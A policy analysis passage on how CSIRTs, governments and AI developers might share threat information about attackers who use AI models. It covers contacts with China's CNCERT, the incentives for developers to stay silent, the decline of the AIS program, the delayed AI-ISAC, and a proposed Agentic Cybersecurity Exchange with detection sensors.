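The attacker in the South Korean bank case mainly used a DeepSeek model, but the prompts may have gone to another company that hosted it, perhaps outside China. So a CSIRT first has to find out where the model was running, which it can learn from an exposed attack server.

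When the evidence does point to a Chinese company, a warning could in theory reach it through CNCERT, China's national team. CNCERT belongs to FIRST and APCERT, and it has met regularly with its Japanese and South Korean counterparts since 2013. KISA could ask CNCERT to contact DeepSeek, or write to DeepSeek itself. It is unclear whether KISA tried either in this case, or whether DeepSeek would have answered.

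The direct route between the United States and China is weaker. In 2015 the two countries agreed to answer each other's requests about malicious cyber activity and set up a hotline, but relations have since worsened a great deal. American agencies and companies blame Chinese state hackers for several of the campaigns that used AI agents, including GTG-1002 and the attack on ConnectWise. An investigator who sends CNCERT the address of a server used by such a group may be warning the attackers. CNCERT has published reports accusing US intelligence of hacking Chinese companies.

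Chinese law gives foreigners another reason to hesitate before sending warnings to China. Since 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within two days, and foreign governments fear that Chinese intelligence uses these reports to plan attacks. That is a good reason not to send details of an unpatched flaw to China unless the product's maker is there, but it matters much less for a report that a thief is using a particular DeepSeek account.

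Politics can also cut members off from the shared networks. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of US export rules, and suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022. If CNCERT lost its place, other teams would lose one of their few contacts for crimes that also harm China.

A Chinese developer that learns of an attack abroad may have no clear legal duty to tell the victim's government. Özcan and colleagues say that China's 2023 rules for generative AI cover both open and closed models but deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. They also found no international consensus on how to govern open-weight models.

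Narrow requests about ordinary crime are the most promising. South Korea's KISA could ask China's CNCERT or DeepSeek to close an attacker's account and preserve its records, giving the time of the theft and the exact text of a few prompts recovered from the attacker's server. This would reveal nothing about South Korea's intelligence sources or any unpatched flaw. With an American victim's consent, Japan or Singapore could make a similar request on the victim's behalf if a message from the US government seemed likely to go unanswered.

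## Why do companies hold back, and would a new exchange help?

A developer may have permission to send a warning and know whom to contact, yet still keep quiet. Sending the warning costs it money and may embarrass it, while most of the benefit goes to others. Earlier sharing schemes worked best when attackers were targeting the members themselves or when sharing was automatic. Two newer proposals would bring AI developers into a sharing scheme. The US government promised one, the AI-ISAC, in July 2025 but had not visibly launched it by early December 2026. The other, the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, is a think-tank design from May 2026.

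### What a developer risks by sharing

A developer that reports an attack by one of its customers admits that its safeguards failed. The news coverage can also be unfair. At least two headlines about the campaign against the Mexican government named Claude but not OpenAI's model, which the attacker also used.

A developer can benefit from publishing a report about a foreign spy group that it caught and expelled, because the report suggests that its monitoring works. But it gets no public credit for privately sending a CSIRT a list of addresses. Developers therefore have more reason to publish a polished account weeks later than to send a rough warning at once. This may partly explain why Anthropic's GTG-1002 report described the events in detail but contained no indicators of compromise.

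Business customers put confidential documents and source code into these models. A developer that quotes an attacker's prompts reminds those customers that it could read their prompts too. Security researchers and hired testers can easily run an open-weight model on their own computers instead.

Rivals may also benefit, because their sales staff could mention the incident to customers and their engineers could copy a detection method that took months to develop. Even a routine report takes work, because somebody has to check the facts, remove personal data, consult the lawyers and answer the recipient's questions. Mittelsteadt and colleagues list similar deterrents and add the risk that a shared database leaks. They also note that the effort and expertise needed keep many organizations out of sharing schemes.

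Uncertain legal protection makes companies more reluctant to share. According to FDD (2026), when the US information-sharing law lapsed in September 2025, some companies said they would keep sharing, while others declined to say whether they would.

### Why silence pays

In this invented example, two AI developers, A and B, have some of the same criminals among their customers. Sharing information about them costs each developer €300,000 a year in staff time, legal advice and bad publicity. Each saves €500,000 a year because the other's information lets it close accounts sooner.

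| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gains €200,000, B gains €200,000 | A loses €300,000, B gains €500,000 |
| **A stays silent** | A gains €500,000, B loses €300,000 | Neither gains anything |

A is €300,000 better off if it stays silent, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both stay silent although both would be better off if both shared.

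The table leaves out victims' losses. If each developer's reports would also prevent €2 million in thefts from banks and hospitals, silence costs society €4.4 million a year, but the developers bear only €400,000 of that cost.

The developers face this choice every year. If they faced it only once, making reports cheaper wouldn't be enough, because each developer would still do better by staying silent as long as sharing cost anything. Suppose each developer stops sharing for good once it learns that the other has held back. A developer that goes silent then gains €500,000 once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps sharing gains €200,000 every year. If the developers value future money the same as present money, sharing pays when the chance that the arrangement survives another year is at least the cost divided by the benefit, here 60%. Cheaper reports help in this case, because cutting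 the cost to €100,000 lowers the threshold to 20%.

This assumes that each developer notices when the other withholds information. In practice, A can't easily tell whether B found no attackers or found some and didn't report them. If the arrangement has a 90% chance of surviving each year, sharing is worthwhile only if A has at least a one-in-six chance each year of noticing that B held back. If the chance of survival is 60%, A would have to notice every time.

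An exchange can also send warnings only to companies that share their own. Then if B shares, A does better by sharing too. But A still loses money if it shares and B doesn't, so several companies would have to start together. A subsidy for sharing, or a fine for not sharing, of more than €300,000 a year would persuade a company to share even before others do.

A rule like this suits companies that have information to trade. It would shut out small hospitals and poor countries' CSIRTs, which need warnings but have few of their own to offer.

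### Automated Indicator Sharing

The largest test of government-run sharing in the United States is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free, voluntary program that CISA created in 2016. Members' computers send indicators and defensive measures to CISA in a standard format, and CISA's system passes them to the other members. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, gives the yearly figures.

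| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants in AIS fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The volume of indicators depended mostly on one or two contributors. In 2022, a federal agency that had been sharing about 9 million indicators stopped, and the collection for federal agencies shrank by 99%. The Record reports that the agency had unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system to AIS.

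The recovery in 2024 also came mostly from one participant. A private cybersecurity platform joined that March and began passing on what its customers contributed. It supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one, more than 4 million items in each. Without it, the year's total would have been 2.3 million at most. Many of its items may also have been counted twice, once in each collection.

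More indicators didn't necessarily make AIS more useful. DHS OIG (2022) had already found limited improvement in information quality in 2019 and 2020, when participation was still growing. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) says that many recipients ignore the government's feeds because the indicators lack the context needed to act on them safely. The FBI's undated list of December 2026 also lacked that context.

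The inspector general blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep members. The inspector general also asked 135 participants for their opinions, but only ten replied, all private companies. Those interviewed found AIS useful, but members who saw no value in it were probably less likely to respond. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year per participant in 2024. CISA said in 2025 that it had no immediate plans to close AIS and would finish weighing its costs and benefits by June 30, 2026.

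American agencies kept sharing information despite the decline of AIS. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines the findings of several inspectors general, concluded that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024. Besides AIS, agencies used email, written reports, websites, meetings and a separate system for top-secret information. The Treasury, which now houses the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws, did not use AIS to receive indicators.

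The Internet Governance Project concludes from AIS that central government clearinghouses don't deliver timely help. It would rather give defenders powerful models directly, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. That works well for software flaws, because the owner of the software can find and fix them. But a hospital that searches its own code with the best available model won't learn that an attacker already has one of its passwords unless someone who has seen the attacker tells it.

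### Feeds, banks, power companies and fraud

Two studies from 2020 suggest why pooling information is worthwhile and why it often disappoints. In *A Different Cup of TI?*, Bouwman and colleagues compared the indicators sold by two leading threat intelligence companies. For 22 attacker groups that both companies tracked, the indicators overlapped by only 2.5% to 4% on average. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, one company listed it about a month after the other, on average. In *Quality Evaluation of Cyber Threat Intelligence Feeds*, Griffioen, Booij and Doerr found that most indicators in 24 free feeds had been active for at least 20 days before a feed listed them.

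Because the sources overlap so little, each source covers a small part of what attackers do, and a customer learns much more from several than from one. But combining them doesn't make the entries arrive sooner. In Japan's ARTEX attacks, the servers for which JPCERT/CC gave end dates stayed active for 27 days at most. A feed with a 20-day delay would have left companies about a week to block the longest-running servers. Both studies are old, and they cover ordinary attacks. Developers' records might arrive sooner, since they can begin before the attacker reaches the victim.

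American power companies avoid part of this delay by sharing automatically. Under the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), a utility installs a passive device that sends information about its network traffic to a central team in near real time. The team can notice when one unfamiliar server contacts five utilities in a morning, even if each utility saw only one connection. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that CRISP covers about 70% of the North American electricity market, which shows that competing or neighboring companies will accept such sensors on a large scale, given suitable rules for anonymizing data and splitting costs. The coverage figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sensors have stopped.

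Banks share threat information through FS-ISAC, the financial sector's ISAC, which has members from more than 70 countries. The largest American institutions also formed an inner group, the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center, for threats that could endanger the whole financial system. By 2018 that group was working with US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, to disrupt attackers. Members of a small group can more easily trust each other with sensitive details, but the banks outside it may learn less or learn it later.

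Banks have a selfish reason to share warnings, because the gang that robs one bank often tries the next. Eight large American telecom companies apparently reached the same conclusion in May 2026, when they set up their own ISAC (BriefGlance's *Telecom Giants Unite, Form C2 ISAC to Fight AI-Powered Cyber Threats* (2026)). An AI developer has less reason to share, because when one of its customers robs a bank, the bank loses the money and the developer loses only a customer and perhaps some reputation.

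The Global Signal Exchange is a closer comparison. Google launched it in 2024 to combat online fraud, and Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have joined. Here too, most victims are outside the exchange. Members share "signals", such as the address of a fake shop, so other companies can remove the same criminal's advertisements or accounts. The exchange has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of those it shares are new to the recipient.

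The exchange is encouraging, because large technology companies chose to build and pay for it. But fraud signals are easier to share than an AI developer's logs, because the address of a fake shop is already public and reveals no private conversations. Platforms also have a commercial reason to fight fraud, since it annoys their users and advertisers. The figure of 700 million signals measures activity, and the number of people the exchange saved from fraud would be a better measure, though much harder to count.

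### What exists of the AI-ISAC?

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security would set it up, working with a Commerce Department center for AI standards and the White House's cyber director. It would be the first ISAC for a technology used in every sector.

In the last detailed official account, on February 3, 2026, senior CISA official Nick Andersen said that a draft memo with several options was circulating within the government and that he knew of no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that officials were still deciding how to balance government and industry leadership and didn't want to duplicate something companies already had. No launch had become public by early December, 16 months after the plan.

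The government can move faster when the president orders it to. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) shows that Gold Eagle was ready in mid-July, about six weeks after the order that created it. The administration hasn't publicly explained the AI-ISAC's delay. It may have given Gold Eagle priority, or may expect other bodies to do the ISAC's work.

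A private "AI-ISAC" already exists, separate from the government's planned center of the same name. An association of information-sharing groups opened it at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida in October 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). A developer that wants to report an attack should check which of the two it has found.

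It is also unclear whether the government's version would focus on attacks by AI or attacks on AI. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want it mainly to protect the models, by having developers and national security agencies share intelligence about spies or insiders who try to tamper with a model so that it secretly works for someone else. Cybersecurity Dive expected it to cover more, including autonomous malware and phishing.

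Protecting developers first could be the better way to start, even for those who care mostly about other victims. A developer that receives warnings about spies in its own network has a reason to join and to stay on good terms with its partners. The center could then make reporting attacks on outsiders a condition of membership. The government would have to enforce that condition strictly, or developers could take the intelligence and offer little in return. CNAS (2026) notes that the administration's approach relies heavily on voluntary cooperation.

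A related proposal would give developers more government help by declaring AI a critical infrastructure sector, alongside the existing 16, such as energy and health care. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation. The report defines the sector broadly, from chips and data centers to models and the platforms that run them, and recommends that CISA lead its cyber defense. CISA already looks after eight sectors and has experience with problems that cross several of them.

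The designation can bring free help with incidents, security software and threat intelligence tailored to the sector. It would also settle which agency a developer should call first. But it wouldn't by itself require developers to report what their customers do. If the government extended CIRCIA, its planned incident reporting rule, to the new sector, developers might have to report attacks on their own systems, which is different from reporting customers' activity.

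Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, thinks the government will eventually treat at least the leading models as critical infrastructure, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. He also expects agencies to fight over which one leads. Supporters of the space and cloud industries have asked for the same status.

### The Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an exchange devoted only to attacks by AI agents. Its members would protect the public as well as themselves, and it would work across borders. It would have three functions:

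- It would collect evidence from members and outside partners and look for patterns that no single company can see.
- It would send alerts to the organizations at risk and receive reports from governments.
- It would help members act together, for example by closing an attacker's accounts at several companies on the same day.

AI developers would be the core members. They would include smaller developers, because attackers can combine models. Cloud companies would join too, since they may notice someone running an open-weight model on rented servers. The designers want members from many countries and want members to trust each other, but those aims conflict. They therefore propose an inner circle of the most important companies, like the one the banks created. Membership would be broader than in the Frontier Model Forum, which leaves out cloud companies that don't develop or deploy advanced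 models of their own.

National CSIRTs would remain outside the membership. They would send the exchange evidence from victims and pass its alerts on in their own countries. This division makes sense because a CSIRT, unlike the exchange, knows whom to call at a hospital. But the design doesn't give CSIRTs a right to alerts or set a deadline for sending them. If members could delay an alert that embarrassed one of them, a CSIRT would be no better off than it is now. A rule requiring the exchange to alert the affected country's CSIRT within 24 hours, even if members object, would help victims more than giving CSIRTs a seat on a committee.

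The proposal leaves the structure open and considers three options.

| Structure | How it would work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | One team analyzes everything | Sees whole campaigns and avoids duplicated costs | One failure affects everyone, and national laws may block transfers |
| Federated | Regional or sector centers share data and analysis with a central team | Leaves some control with each region | Needs agreement on who decides what |
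| Separate | Independent national or regional exchanges use common standards | Easiest for governments to accept | Data may be inconsistent, and campaigns may fall between exchanges |

The federated structure seems the most practical. A European center could keep account names and chat excerpts in Europe and send the central team only the target, the time and the address of the attacker's server. The central team could still notice an attack on thirty organizations in ten countries.

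The most ambitious part of the proposal is a version of CRISP's sensors for AI developers. A program where customers' requests enter a developer's systems would look for signs of an attacking agent, such as an unusual sequence of tools, and send these signs to the exchange in near real time. The alternative is a shared network of honeypots on members' platforms. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend testing both with a few companies first.

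Sensors could help most when an attacker splits the work between different companies' models. Suppose a criminal asks one company's model to interpret a scan of a Belgian hospital's network and another company's model to write code for breaking into the hospital's login page. Either request alone could come from a security tester the hospital hired. If both companies' sensors report the same target within an hour, the exchange can ask both companies to take a closer look. The hospital might still have ordered a test, so someone would have to ask it.

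The money could come from one or more governments, which would write the duty to protect the public into the contract. The United States is the obvious sponsor because many large AI and cloud companies are American, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues worry about recent uncertainty over its cyber budgets and also suggest a trusted middle power or a group of countries. Staff from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency reviewed their report, but that doesn't commit Singapore to anything.

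Membership fees could also fund an exchange. The Global Signal Exchange charges most members but admits some bodies, such as national police forces, for free. An AI exchange could likewise admit CSIRTs for free. As a rough guide to the cost, splitting AIS's $12 million a year among 20 paying members would come to $600,000 each. An exchange that analyzes developers' traffic would probably need more money, though cloud companies could donate computing power, as Google does for the Global Signal Exchange.

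### Would developers take part?

An ordinary ISAC would do little to change developers' incentives. Each developer would still decide, case by case, whether to report something embarrassing, and the others couldn't tell what it had left out. With sensors, a member decides once to join, and sharing is then automatic. If a member switches its sensor off, the others notice immediately.

The difficulty then comes when a company decides whether to join. A power company's sensor mostly records which computers contact each other, but an AI developer's would sit next to customers' conversations, and some business contracts forbid the developer to keep those conversations. A developer could reasonably fear losing customers to a rival that advertises having no sensor. All the large developers would have to join at about the same time, or a government would have to make membership a condition of something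 they want, such as public contracts.

AIS depended on very few contributors, and the exchange would too, because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. If one large developer left after a dispute, the exchange could suddenly lose most of its information about one family of models. A minimum notice period of a year would at least give the other members time to adjust.

Experts consider sharing important but less cost-effective than some other security improvements. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements to AI security. Sharing information and incidents came second for importance but sixth for cost-effectiveness, behind plans for responding to incidents, which came third. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells AI security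 services, though the company doesn't obviously gain from this part of the ranking.

### Does the field need another body?

IT-ISAC, the ISAC for the information technology industry, thinks AI doesn't need a separate ISAC. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody creates a separate ISAC for phishing. IT-ISAC's members already discuss AI threats, and ISACs in different sectors exchange information through a national council. The government can already share what it knows about AI attacks with the existing ISACs.

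There are already many such initiatives. In May 2026, American companies launched the telecom ISAC and the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, whose main goal is better national planning for a major cyber crisis (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*). Gold Eagle, ANCHOR-CI and the proposed SAFE exchange followed within three months. Each needs time from the same security staff, who also have to investigate the attacks.

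Mittelsteadt and colleagues reply that existing ISACs protect their own members, are organized by industry and cover many kinds of threats. An agent can attack a bank, a hospital and a power company in the same hour, and only the developer or the cloud company may see all three attacks. They apply some of the same criticism to the AI-ISAC. A broad mandate could spread its staff too thinly, its government funding could disappear, and companies may not want to give chat logs to a government-led body. A purely American center would miss much of what happens in other countries. They would still accept the AI-ISAC as a starting point if a global exchange proves too difficult legally.

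IT-ISAC is right about indicators that victims find, because channels for sharing them already exist. Its argument is weaker for developers' own records, because no ISAC routinely compares those across companies on behalf of outsiders. This is a reason to create a new function, but an existing organization could take it on. Two or three developers could run the sensor trial through the Frontier Model Forum or CISA's existing program with companies. If the trial found attacks that each developer had missed on its own, the case for a separate exchange would be much stronger.

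### A collection worth stealing

A central store of logs from several AI developers would be a tempting target. A thief could read private conversations and learn which accounts the companies suspected and how their detectors work. The agency that left AIS in 2022 had security concerns about moving data there, even though AIS handles mostly technical indicators.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge the danger and recommend strong security, methods that analyze data while it stays with each member, and research into the smallest amount of data an exchange would need. However, they think detection may require members to share raw telemetry in real time. Sharing less data limits what a thief can steal, but it also makes it easier to miss an attack whose separate pieces all look harmless.

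A trial could begin cautiously, with each sensor sending only the time, a general description of the activity and a scrambled version of the target's name. The exchange would delete everything after 30 days unless it matched something. Scrambling alone offers hospital names limited protection, since a thief could scramble a list of all hospitals and compare the results. Members would therefore need to scramble names with a shared secret key, stored away from the data. A thief who stole both the key and the data would still learn much less than from the original chats.

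### Attacks that no member can see

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer sends no data to any member of the exchange. Mittelsteadt and colleagues concede that such attacks would remain hard to observe under any scheme. They expect cloud companies to see some of the other attacks, and expect attackers to keep using the best commercial models for the hardest steps. Honeypots can also detect an agent without help from whoever runs its model.

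Cloud companies may see less than this suggests. They know who rented a server and how heavily it is used, but often can't see what the customer does on it. To the cloud company, an open-weight model attacking a bank may look much like one answering a shop's customers until somebody complains about the server's traffic.

In the attacks on South Korean banks, an exchange would have missed most of the evidence unless its members included DeepSeek or another company hosting DeepSeek's model. But the attacker also used Grok and apparently Claude. If the developers of those models had been members, they could have detected part of the campaign, and the exchange could have told KISA. The banks' own logs would still have been the quickest source of the attacker's addresses.

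As open-weight models improve, developers of commercial models will probably hold less of the evidence about attacks. An exchange that takes three years to negotiate could open after many attackers have stopped renting models from its members. A small trial in 2027 would show sooner how much members can still see, and from the start it could include companies that host open-weight models for paying customers.
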